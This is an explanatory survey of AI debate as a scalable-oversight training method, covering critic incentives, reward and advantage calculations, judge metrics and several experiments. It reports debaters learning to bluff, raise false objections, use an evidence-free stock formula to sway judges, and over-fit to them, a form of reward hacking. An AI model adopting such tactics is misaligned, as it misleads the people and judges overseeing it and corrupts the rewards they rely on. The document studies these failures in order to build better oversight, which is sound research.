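The reward influenced the critic more than its instructions did. One prompt called the critic an "Honest Broker" and told it to confirm correct solutions. Another told it to give the strongest evidence against the solution or, if it found no error, to direct the judge to the part that most needed checking. Critics given the first prompt often conceded early in training but rarely did later. Both prompts led to the same adversarial nitpicking, because a critic earns almost nothing when it concedes that an answer is right.

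A critic that is free to agree therefore works well for testing the judge, where the goal is to give the judge useful information. In training, requiring the critic to object keeps it searching for errors, but also leads it to raise false objections to correct answers.

### Who speaks last

Khan and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously, so that each saw only the arguments from earlier rounds. The judge then read each debate twice, with the debaters' order swapped, since AI judges can favour an argument because of where it appears on the page.

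A debate about a single proposal has to start sequentially because the critic needs an answer to respond to, but later rounds can be simultaneous. In the format of Elasky and colleagues, the critic reads the answer and takes its stance, and then both debaters write at the same time for two rounds.

Carro and colleagues found that the second speaker had an advantage in sequential debates. Each pair of models held 290 debates, taking turns to speak first. If the order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145, but it won significantly more in five of the six pairings. This is plausible, since the second speaker can respond to everything its opponent says, while its own last turn goes unanswered.

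Speaking order may not account for the whole effect, though. The first speaker chose its side after reading a description of the judge, and often gave up its own view to please that judge. This often left the second speaker with the side the first had privately preferred, which may have been easier to defend before the real judge, who was instructed to be objective.

In a debate with one answer and one critique, the critic has the last word. Kenton and colleagues regard this advantage as partly intended, because the proposer must write an answer that holds up against objections it has not seen. But since the proposer cannot reply, the last word helps a critic that is bluffing as much as one with a valid objection.

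Designers can add a rebuttal, which gives the proposer the last word. The proposer can use it to expose a bluff or to bluff in return, and the judge has a longer transcript to read. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals improved the proposer's accuracy on two sets of tasks and reduced it on a third.

### Reasoning that the judge cannot see

In most of these formats, a debater first reasons in a private section and then writes a statement for the others. A critic can use the private section to check an objection before raising it. Arcadia Alignment turned this reasoning off to save money, and the critics in its debates often worked through several flaws in public, finding each time that the flaw was not real. When a critic then reached a real error, its earlier false alarms had given the judge reason to doubt it.

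Private reasoning also lets a debater plan a deception where the judge cannot see it. But if the judge read the reasoning before voting, training would reward reasoning that looks convincing, and the reasoning would become another part of the argument. Kenton and colleagues kept the reasoning private and did not limit its length, but they limited the number of words in the visible critique.

### From an answer to a reward

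Suppose the question is how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5. A debate in the format of Kenton and colleagues might go as follows:

1. **Answer.** The proposer sorts the numbers by their first digit. If that digit is 1, the other two must add up to 4, which is possible in 5 ways. First digits of 2, 3, 4 and 5 allow 4, 3, 2 and 1 ways. The total is 15.
2. **Critique.** The critic privately confirms that 15 is correct, but it gains nothing by saying so. It objects that the solution has overlooked numbers containing zeros, such as 104 and 500.
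3. **Verdict.** The judge decides whether 15 is correct, and does so eight times independently. Six of the eight votes go to the proposer. The other two accept the critic's objection, although the count does include 104 and 500.
4. **Reward.** The proposer receives 6/8, or 0.75, and the critic receives the remaining 0.25.

If *v* of the eight votes favour the proposer, the rewards are

proposer: r = v / 8  
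critic: 1 − r

The two rewards always add to 1. Subtracting a half from each would make the game zero-sum without changing anyone's best strategy. If the proposer also writes a rebuttal, that turn earns the same reward as the answer. Kenton and colleagues penalize debaters for breaking the format. For example, a debater that fails to mark off its private reasoning properly receives −1 instead of its reward.

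Eight votes give a steadier signal than one, because the same judge can reach different verdicts on the same debate. But averaging the votes also rewards arguments that persuade the judge only a minority of the time. If the votes always split six to two against the objection about zeros, it would lose every majority vote but still earn 0.25 each time. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar in their runs, where critics' complaints about ambiguous wording in a problem sometimes earned a fraction of the reward but rarely won a majority.

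The judge is told that only the final answer counts, that it should ignore persuasive language, and that the critic will look for flaws even in a correct solution. But a solution can have a real gap in its reasoning and still reach the right answer, so when the critic finds such a gap, the judge may have to solve the problem itself. In theory, a debate spares the judge that work by narrowing the dispute to a single step.

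### From rewards to updates

A reward of 0.75 means little without a comparison. On an easy question, most answers might earn 0.9, and on a hard one, 0.75 might be the best result so far. A common method is to sample several attempts at the same turn and subtract their mean reward from each. The difference is called the advantage:

A = r − mean reward of the group

The algorithm then uses the advantage instead of the raw reward, so even an attempt with a high reward becomes less likely if that reward is below its group's mean. The further the reward is from the mean, the more the attempt's likelihood changes.

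The table below shows four answers to the digit question and four critiques of the first answer. The third column shows each reward minus the mean for the same role, which is 0.5 for the proposer and 0.125 for the critic. The last column shows what the values would be if the algorithm instead subtracted the mean of all eight rewards, about 0.31.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage within the role | Advantage with a pooled mean |
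|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: 15, counted by first digit | 0.75 | +0.25 | +0.44 |
| Answer: 15, using a formula | 0.625 | +0.125 | +0.31 |
| Answer: 15, with no explanation | 0.5 | 0 | +0.19 |
| Answer: 21, counting numbers such as 005 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.19 |
| Critique: numbers with zeros are missing | 0.25 | +0.125 | −0.06 |
| Critique: the wording is ambiguous | 0.125 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Critique: the sum needs a proof | 0.125 | 0 | −0.19 |
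| Critique: concedes that 15 is right | 0 | −0.125 | −0.31 |

Training pushes the wrong answer down the most, as it should. The unexplained 15 is right but gets no push in either direction, because half the votes went against it. The proposer is therefore learning to be convincing as well as correct. The critic is learning to favor false claims over honest concessions, since the false claim about zeros scored higher than the other critiques and the honest concession scored lowest.

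With a pooled mean, the algorithm would discourage every critique, even the most successful, and encourage an unexplained answer just because proposers do well on this question. These offsets cancel out over enough samples, but they add a lot of noise when there are only a few per question. *Breaking the Impasse* (2026), a paper on self-play between language models, likewise recommends a separate baseline for each role, because a shared one fits neither role when the game favours one side.

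Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, used a running average instead of a group mean. They trained language models on noughts and crosses, a simplified poker and a negotiation game. After each game, the baseline *b* for a role moves slightly towards that role's latest reward *R*:

b ← α · b + (1 − α) · R

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how slowly the baseline changes. With separate baselines, the model's average score on reasoning benchmarks rose from 40% to 47%. In the comparison run, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score fell from 44% to 40%. Because that run had no baseline at all, the experiment does not isolate the benefit of giving each role its own baseline. Kenton and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm for their debates, and its updates may differ in detail from those in the table.

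### One model in both roles

The proposer and the critic are usually one model with different prompts, so training in either role updates the same weights. This saves memory, and Liu and colleagues point out that it also makes the opponent steadily harder to beat, since each role soon faces any improvement in the other.

A fixed opponent is easier to exploit. When Liu and colleagues trained a model against a fixed version of Gemini, its win rate rose from zero to 62.5%, but its reasoning improved less than it did under self-play. They concluded that the model had found weaknesses in that opponent. In preliminary debate runs by Kenton and colleagues, a frozen critic did no better than a lone judge. They took this as a sign that the critic must learn alongside the proposer.

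Arcadia Alignment got a different result with best-of-N sampling. Adding a critic often helped, but selecting the critiques that did best against the proposer helped little more than using unselected ones. The two results may be compatible, because picking the best of ten samples is much weaker optimisation than a long training run. A trained critic may only be necessary once the proposer has learned to beat an untrained one.

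Training two roles in one debate also requires a way to tell which turn deserves the credit. Kenton and colleagues handled this as follows:

1. They picked one turn of the debate at random.
2. The model wrote all the earlier turns once, and these stayed fixed.
3. The model wrote several versions of the chosen turn.
4. Each version continued to the end of the debate and received its own verdict.
5. The algorithm updated the model only on the chosen turn.

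If the chosen turn is the critique, every version criticizes the same answer, so differences in reward come mostly from the critiques. If the chosen turn is the answer, each version gets one new critique. A good answer can then score badly because its critique was unusually effective, and the judge's eight votes don't reduce this kind of luck.

After training, developers use only the proposer's first answer, because the purpose of the debate was to produce an accurate reward. Kenton and colleagues say that they mostly do not care what the critic does, as long as it leads to correct and aligned first answers. The deployed model writes no critiques. But if the proposer and critic share weights, the deployed model has also been trained to win as the critic. Discarding the critiques does not remove what the model learned by writing them, so a test of manipulation has to examine the deployed answers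 as well as the debates.

### What the extra turns cost

Debate training is slower than training with a lone judge. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable. About half of each batch went to training critiques, so only the other half directly improved the answers. Adding a rebuttal makes three turns, each of which gets about a third of the batch. Debate runs also needed more steps to reach their best accuracy, and the extra turns made the software more complicated.

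Sharing weights may also slow learning, because an update that helps the critic can interfere with what the proposer has learned. Two separate models would avoid this but take twice the memory.

A published estimate for a 30-billion-parameter model gives some idea of the price. It assumes four visible turns, in which the proposer and the critic each speak twice, and 64 questions per training step with eight debates on each. Those 512 debates involve roughly the following amounts of text, priced at the rates of a commercial training service:

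| Use | Tokens per step | Price per million tokens | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts and earlier turns | 5 million | $0.12 | $0.60 |
| Writing reasoning and arguments | 2 million | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| Updating the weights | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total is about $2.50 per step, or $250 for a run of 100 steps, which covers the debaters but not the judge. This is low for hard tasks, because it assumes a model that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time and writes at most 768 tokens for each piece of private reasoning or visible argument. Comparing four set-ups with three runs each would cost about $3,000, and a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much.

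Best-of-N sampling avoids training, but it isn't necessarily cheaper. Arcadia Alignment sampled 50 answers per question, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater, this took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500 per question.

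## Testing the judge and the format before training

Before paying for a training run, developers can check whether a critic helps the judge. The policy answers a set of questions with known answers, and the judge labels each response correct or incorrect twice, first without a critique and then with one. If the labels match the answer key more often with the critique, debate would give the policy a more accurate reward, at least until the debaters start adapting to the judge.

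The right comparison for debate is a judge who sees only the answer, because that is all a judge sees in training without debate. Many studies instead compare debate with consultancy, where the proposer argues for its answer unopposed. Judges can do better with debate than with consultancy simply because the unopposed arguments misled them.

Better labels do not guarantee a better policy. Arcadia Alignment notes that a policy can also improve without any rise in the judge's accuracy, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

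### Counting the judge's mistakes

A false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. The table gives the number of each for 120 visual puzzles that Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted and the weaker Gemini 3 Flash judged. These numbers are calculated from percentages that Elasky and colleagues report.

| | Right, accepted (TP) | Right, rejected (FN) | Wrong, accepted (FP) | Wrong, rejected (TN) |
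|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 74 | 1 | 22 | 23 |
| Debate | 75 | 0 | 10 | 35 |

The judge's accuracy was 81% with consultancy and 92% with debate. But accuracy can flatter a judge when most answers are right, since one that accepted all 120 would already score 63%. The F1 score therefore treats right and wrong answers separately. For right answers it is

F1 = 2 · TP / (2 · TP + FP + FN)

and for wrong answers TN takes the place of TP. With consultancy, the two scores are 0.87 and 0.67. Their average, called macro-F1, is 0.77, and with debate it is 0.91.

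Macro-F1 depends on how often the judge accepts an answer. If half the answers are right, a judge that randomly accepts half of them scores 0.50, while one that randomly accepts 90% scores only about 0.40. Consultancy makes judges more willing to accept answers, so part of debate's lead over consultancy could come from the metric itself.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) avoids this problem:

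MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, no matter how often it says yes. In the puzzle example, the MCC is 0.60 with consultancy and 0.83 with debate. Kenton and colleagues tracked it throughout their training runs and counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

A simpler measure with the same advantage is *a* − *f*, the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. Statisticians call this Youden's J. It equals the average extra reward that a policy earns for being right. In the example, it is 0.50 with consultancy and 0.78 with debate.

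By this measure, a rise in *f* is exactly as bad as an equal fall in *a*. Elasky and colleagues still argue that false positives do more harm in training, because they reward faulty reasoning, while a false negative only withholds reward from a good answer. They did not test this, but it is plausible, since training reinforces whatever wrong answers the judge accepts. Rejecting right answers pushes the policy to explain them more clearly, which usually does no harm. The argument is weaker when a critic is also being trained, because a critic that must object is rewarded when the judge rejects a right answer.

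### Evidence the judge cannot see

Earlier tests of debate gave mixed results, depending largely on whether the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people about the reading passages in QuALITY did not make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that longer debates between skilled people helped judges who could not see the passage, but debates between copies of GPT-4 did not. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models did help judges, again with the passage hidden from them. In the same year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found smaller and less consistent gains on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from debaters retrieving evidence rather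 than from judges getting better at checking arguments.

### Five debaters and their judges

Elasky and colleagues hid nothing from the judge in their experiments. They used 976 competitive programming problems, graded by hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. In each of five pairings, a stronger model played both proposer and critic, and a weaker one judged. Working alone, the debaters solved between 61% and 74% of the tasks and the judges between 13% and 65%.

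The judge labelled answers in four formats: the answer alone, the answer with the proposer's unopposed arguments, the answer with a single critique, and a full debate with two further rounds. The critic could agree with the answer. The table gives the gains in macro-F1 points, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Debater and judge | Task | Full debate compared with consultancy | One critique compared with the answer alone |
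|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | +2.3 |

The gains are statistically significant in the first three rows but not in the last two, where the experiment could have missed a real gain of up to about 3 to 5 points. When the researchers later repeated the comparison with Youden's J, debate still outperformed consultancy in the first three rows, so its lead there was not an artefact of macro-F1.

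In those three pairings, false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points as a share of all verdicts when debate replaced consultancy, and false negatives changed by less than 3 points. Against the answer alone, the results differ between pairings:

| Judge | False positives, answer alone | False positives, full debate | False negatives, answer alone | False negatives, full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
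| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0% | 8.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3% | 8.3% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.0% | 18.5% | 21.0% | 0.8% |

When judging alone, Opus 4.5 rejected many correct solutions to puzzles it could not solve. Debate almost eliminated those errors, though the judge accepted slightly more wrong answers. Much of the benefit in this pairing therefore came from a debater confirming that a solution was right. A critic that must always object cannot do that, so the result may not hold in training with such a critic.

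Rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three pairings that benefited, the judge gave the same verdict with and without them in 94 to 99% of cases. Dropping them also saves money. With the Gemini models, a full debate cost about 49 cents per puzzle, while a single critique with its verdict cost about 13 cents. Elasky and colleagues caution that rebuttals might still be useful in training, and Kenton and colleagues did find an advantage there with a weakened judge.

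The critique did more than give the judge extra text to read. On code, the researchers also tried two proposers that independently defended their own solutions. This was not reliably better than one proposer for the larger Qwen models, and it was worse for the smaller ones.

### What the critic and the judge must be able to do

Elasky and colleagues say that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of deferring to it.

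All three successful pairings met the first condition. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the judge at classifying answers, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was only 0.7 points better. A more obvious test, whether the debater is better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not predict the outcome. Every debater passed it, including those whose critiques did not help. The outcome depends instead on how well the judge can already check solutions.

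To test the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program or deriving the puzzle's rule. Among correct verdicts, the shares were as follows:

| Judge | Answer alone | Answer with one critique |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
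| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

For example, one programming task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The program being judged treated any total from *n* upwards as valid, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B reran the sample inputs and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then worked through a three-node example that neither debater had given and rejected the program.

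The gpt-oss judge, by contrast, rejected a valid objection. A program printed 4 for an input of 0 when the correct output was 1, and the critic named that input. The judge drew up a table showing a special rule for 0 that the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The critics made mistakes too, mostly by agreeing with wrong answers. They objected to a correct answer in at most 2% of the puzzle debates but in 3 to 11% of the code debates. The researchers think this is because a false account of what a program does looks plausible to a judge that cannot run the program, whereas a made-up puzzle rule has to fit several visible examples. A critic that learns to bluff in training may therefore succeed more often on code than on puzzles.

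The evidence for the two conditions is suggestive but limited. Both held in three pairings and both failed in two, so the experiment cannot show whether both are necessary. No person checked Claude's classification of the transcripts. In the successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's, which would also happen if the judge copied the critic.

Later figures for the code tasks give some support to that explanation. For the stronger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Harder questions may account for part of the difference, since both models can get them wrong. But a judge that relies this heavily on its critic is risky in training. Copying the critic works only while the critic aims to classify answers accurately, and rewarding it only for rejections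 does not train it to do that.

### Prompts, stronger judges and faulty answer keys

The gain from debate also depends on how well the judge does without it. The original prompt on the code tasks told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to look for a failing input. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's macro-F1 rose from 0.66 to 0.75 on the answer alone and from 0.69 to 0.77 with consultancy. With debate, the score hardly changed. Debate's gain over consultancy therefore fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the original gain came from a prompt that lowered the judge's score with consultancy. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse in every format, partly because its verdicts were more often unreadable.

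A stronger judge reduced the gain further. With Qwen3.5-122B as proposer, critic and judge, debate beat consultancy by 3.3 points under the original prompt and by a statistically insignificant 1.9 under the simpler one. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit by using a better judge instead of adding a critic, but not when the policy is already the strongest model available.

Faulty answer keys can also distort the test. In an earlier experiment by the same group on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks, the judge's false positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% with the answer alone. The researchers later traced this to faults in the benchmark. In one task, the instructions asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last day. For 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the benchmark's test required nine. Both debaters followed the instructions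 and the judge rightly accepted their programs, but this was scored as a mistake. An automated review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks.

The researchers at first avoided mathematics because a solution can reach the right final answer by bad reasoning, so that the answer key and a careful judge disagree. They later added more than 700 competition problems for three of the pairings, with these macro-F1 scores:

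| Debater and judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than consultancy in all three pairings, clearly so in the first two, but only the first pairing scored higher with debate than with the answer alone. The proposer's unopposed arguments had lowered every judge's score, and in the gpt-oss pairing debate did little more than reverse that drop. These results give a developer a reason to try debate training with the larger Qwen models, but little reason to try it with the other two pairings.

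### People and AI models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI models as judges of debates on the same questions. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement over three turns of at most 100 words. Before the debate, the judge chose the statement that seemed true and gave a confidence score, then chose again afterwards.

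The study included 507 people, recruited online and divided among debate, consultancy and several group formats. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

This supports using debate between AI models to help human judges, but less strongly than it might appear. The debate group had only 92 people and the consultancy group 80. The debate group also started well below 50%, so even answering at random the second time would have raised its accuracy by almost 9 points. The two groups' final scores also differ by 9 points, which could easily happen by chance in samples of this size.

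People's more confident judgments were more likely to be correct. In the pooled data from people who had read a debate, 61% of all final judgments were correct, but 74% were correct when confidence was at least 75 out of 100. When the researchers weighted each person's vote by confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A developer who uses human judges could therefore give uncertain verdicts less weight. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added no measurable benefit.

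The AI judges had mixed results:

| Judge | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma-3-4B are statistically significant. All of these models except Gemma still ended up far more accurate than the people. Their training data probably included most of the facts, so debate could add little.

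To make the models start from mistaken views, Carro and colleagues also told them to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy by 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7. It did not help Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy when assigned a false belief fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to abandon it if given strong reasons. A model that kept its false belief may have been following the first instruction.

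Gemma answered most questions correctly before seeing any arguments, but its accuracy fell to chance when it was shown a true and a false argument side by side. A small judge like this would give worse rewards with debate than without it.

Panels of AI judges did not reliably help. Seven judges did no better than three, and copies of the same model tended to adopt the majority view when they discussed a debate, whether or not it was right. Discussion did raise accuracy from 58% to 64% in seven-judge panels that mixed five models. The judges in these panels were also assigned different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity helped.

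### Selecting answers as a stand-in for training

All these experiments measure the judge's labels. Arcadia Alignment tested the next step, whether a policy that tries to win the judge's approval gives more correct answers. It imitated training with best-of-N sampling on 28 questions from three sources: programming problems from LiveCodeBench, puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to be proved in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The team chose questions that the main debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered correctly in more than 5% but at most 60% of attempts. The procedure for each question was as follows:

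1. The debater wrote 50 answers, 50 critiques of each and, in the longer version, rebuttals to the critiques. This produced a tree of possible debates.
2. The judge, usually Qwen3.6-35B, read each debate and replied "yes" or "no" to whether the answer was correct. The probability it gave to "yes" became the proposer's score, and the critic wanted this score to be low.
3. The team simulated a critic that keeps the most damaging of *m* critiques, and gave each answer the score it would get on average against that critic.
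4. It then simulated a proposer that keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, and calculated how often that answer would be correct.

Because *n* and *m* are separate, the team could strengthen one side while leaving the other unchanged. It did not need to generate new text for each setting. If an answer ranks *r*-th from the bottom in a pool of *N*, the chance that best-of-*n* sampling selects it is

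(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and *n* = 10, the top answer has an 18% chance of being selected, and the selected answer has a 65% chance of being among the top five. Judging added about $3 per question to the roughly $500 spent on the debaters.

Without a critic, stronger selection on the programming problems raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct answers. This is over-fitting to the judge, the same pattern as reward hacking in training. But on the ARC puzzles, selection by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

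Adding a critic countered the over-fitting on the programming problems and the Lean proofs, lowering approval and raising accuracy. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on Lean. Debate also did better on programming and puzzles than a proposer given extra reasoning tokens to match the length of the debate, but on Lean the extra reasoning helped more.

Selecting the most damaging critiques added nothing measurable to accuracy. A hypothetical case shows how a critic can help without any such selection. Suppose the judge gives these scores to a right answer and a wrong one:

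| | No critic | Average over typical critiques | Most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answer | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

After a typical critique, the judge already scores the right answer higher. The most damaging critique widens the gap but doesn't change which answer the proposer would choose. A follow-up analysis fits this account. Averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while looking for the harshest one made little difference, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The main result is also uncertain, because stronger selection uses fewer of the sampled critiques, which makes the estimates noisier.

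Results differed between questions in ways the averages do not show. Stronger critics helped on five of the ten programming problems, mainly by finding an input on which the program failed. On another problem, even the best critics could not find such an input, and selecting harsher critiques reduced accuracy.

One of the published examples suggests that the judge did not check such counterexamples closely. The problem asks how many steps a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer's formula gives 6 for a centre with two neighbours. One critic wrongly calculated that 6 was correct, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. Another critic said the true value was 4, and the proposer's chance fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a success, but the true value is 5. (The first step reaches one neighbour,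 and getting from there to the other takes four more on average.) The formula does fail on this input, but the critic's value was wrong too. The judge would presumably have accepted a false counterexample to a correct formula just as readily.

The judge in these experiments had to reply with one word, so it could not work through the calculation. Letting it reason on the programming problems made it more useful when it worked alone but changed little else. The debaters could not reason privately either, unlike those in most training runs.

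Best-of-N sampling can only choose among outputs that the unchanged model already writes. In training, each update makes successful behaviour more common, so the model can arrive at tactics that would almost never appear in 50 samples. Training also carries over from one question to the next, so the policy would learn to use a phrase everywhere if it impressed the judge on every topic, whereas best-of-N sampling starts afresh with each question. Training would change the critic too, and the pilot cannot show whether it would learn to find more real errors or to invent more convincing ones. Arcadia Alignment therefore regards success in this test as necessary for a promising debate format but not sufficient.

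## Training on reading questions: debate against one-sided advocacy

The first experiments to train debaters, instead of selecting among their outputs, were run in 2023 and 2024 on the QuALITY reading questions. As in Khan and colleagues' work, the judge could not see the story and each debater had an assigned answer. These experiments could therefore show whether training debaters helps a judge pick the right answer, but not whether it improves the answers a model gives on its own.

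### The first attempt, at Anthropic

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to write one long argument for each answer. Earlier models had failed to engage with their opponents over several rounds, so neither debater saw what the other wrote. A tool checked the quotations against the story, and the researchers told the judge to trust only the quotations that passed.

The judge, also based on Claude 2, read both arguments and then scored each answer. A debater's reward was the score of its own answer minus the score of the other. The researchers trained the judge at the same time by showing it the correct answers to the 1,586 training questions. They then tested it on 500 new questions, along with a "blind" judge that had the same training but never saw any arguments.

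| Training steps | Accuracy with arguments | Accuracy of the blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, reports that the debaters also improved by 100 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which corresponds to beating their earlier selves about 64% of the time. Bowman thinks the whole system became better at finding the truth even though the dishonest debater was becoming more effective.

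The table cannot show that better debaters caused the improvement, because the judge was also being trained. When the researchers held the judge fixed and compared weaker debaters with stronger ones, they found no strong effect on the judge's accuracy. Most of the gain probably came from training the judge.

In initial runs without judge training, the debaters learned a stock opening for wrong answers. They conceded that the right answer looked correct "at first glance", then claimed that the passage favoured the other one. This formula persuaded the judge, although it needs no evidence. Training the judge alongside the debaters also solved this problem, but such training requires questions with known answers.

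### Correcting an agreeable judge

Khan and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to make debaters and consultants more persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. But the comparison partly measured the AI judge's tendency to agree, since that judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Half of the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so a judge that agrees 90% of the time can be right in at most 60% of cases.

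To make a judge that was harder to exploit, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Before fine-tuning, the model sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time, even before any consultancy training. Its stated confidence was also too high, which matters when confidence serves as the reward. The fine-tuning data were human verdicts on 851 debates and 760 consultancies from earlier studies. Roughly 10% of those verdicts may have been wrong, since the human judges could not read the stories either. Fine-tuning made the judge more accurate, and its probabilities more closely matched how often it was right. Unlike Anthropic's judge, it stayed frozen while the debaters trained.

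### Learning from branching debates

The debaters were copies of Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in a version that could take in a whole story. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, about a fifth of them by people and the rest by GPT-4 Turbo. It then learned from debates against itself. Each debate had two turns, and in each turn both sides wrote at the same time. To find out which speeches worked, the researchers let the debates branch:

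1. They chose one debater as the target. It wrote two versions of its opening speech, and its opponent wrote one.
2. Each version began a separate debate. In each, the target wrote two versions of its second speech and the opponent again wrote one.
3. The judge read the four resulting debates and gave the probability that the target's answer was correct.
4. A second speech received the judge's probability for its own debate as its score. An opening speech received the average over the two debates that followed from it.

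This produced three pairs of speeches. Both speeches in a pair defended the same answer from the same starting point, so a debater did not lose reward just because it was assigned the harder side.

Arnesen and colleagues trained on these pairs with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes the better output in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Ordinary DPO uses only the information about which output is better. Their variant also uses the size of the difference, by first turning the two scores into a target probability:

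P = σ(γ · r(y₀) − γ · r(y₁))

It then compares this with the preference implied by how far training has changed the model:

P_θ = σ(β · [log(π_θ(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)) − log(π_θ(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x))])

The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = H(P, P_θ) − α · π_θ(y_w|x)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The prompt, including the story, the question, the assigned answer and any earlier speeches |
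| y₀, y₁ | The two speeches in the pair |
| r(y) | The score of a speech, between 0 and 1 |
| σ(z) | 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a probability |
| γ | How strongly a difference in scores counts (7 for debate, 10 for consultancy) |
| π_θ(y\|x), π_ref(y\|x) | The probability of the speech under the model in training and under the model before DPO |
| β | How strongly the method resists moving away from the earlier model (0.5) |
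| H | Cross-entropy, which for a given P is smallest when P_θ equals P |
| y_w | The speech with the higher score |
| α | The weight of a small extra term that makes the better speech more likely in absolute terms (0.005) |

The formula above has a minus sign before the last term, where the paper prints a plus sign. With a plus sign, minimising the loss would make the better speech less likely, the opposite of the stated purpose.

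Suppose the two openings score 0.70 and 0.45. With γ at 7, the target probability P is σ(1.75), or about 85%. To match it, training has to raise the first opening's probability relative to the second's by a factor of about 33. If the scores were 0.50 and 0.45, a factor of 2 would be enough. Ordinary DPO would treat both cases alike because it ignores the size of the score gap.

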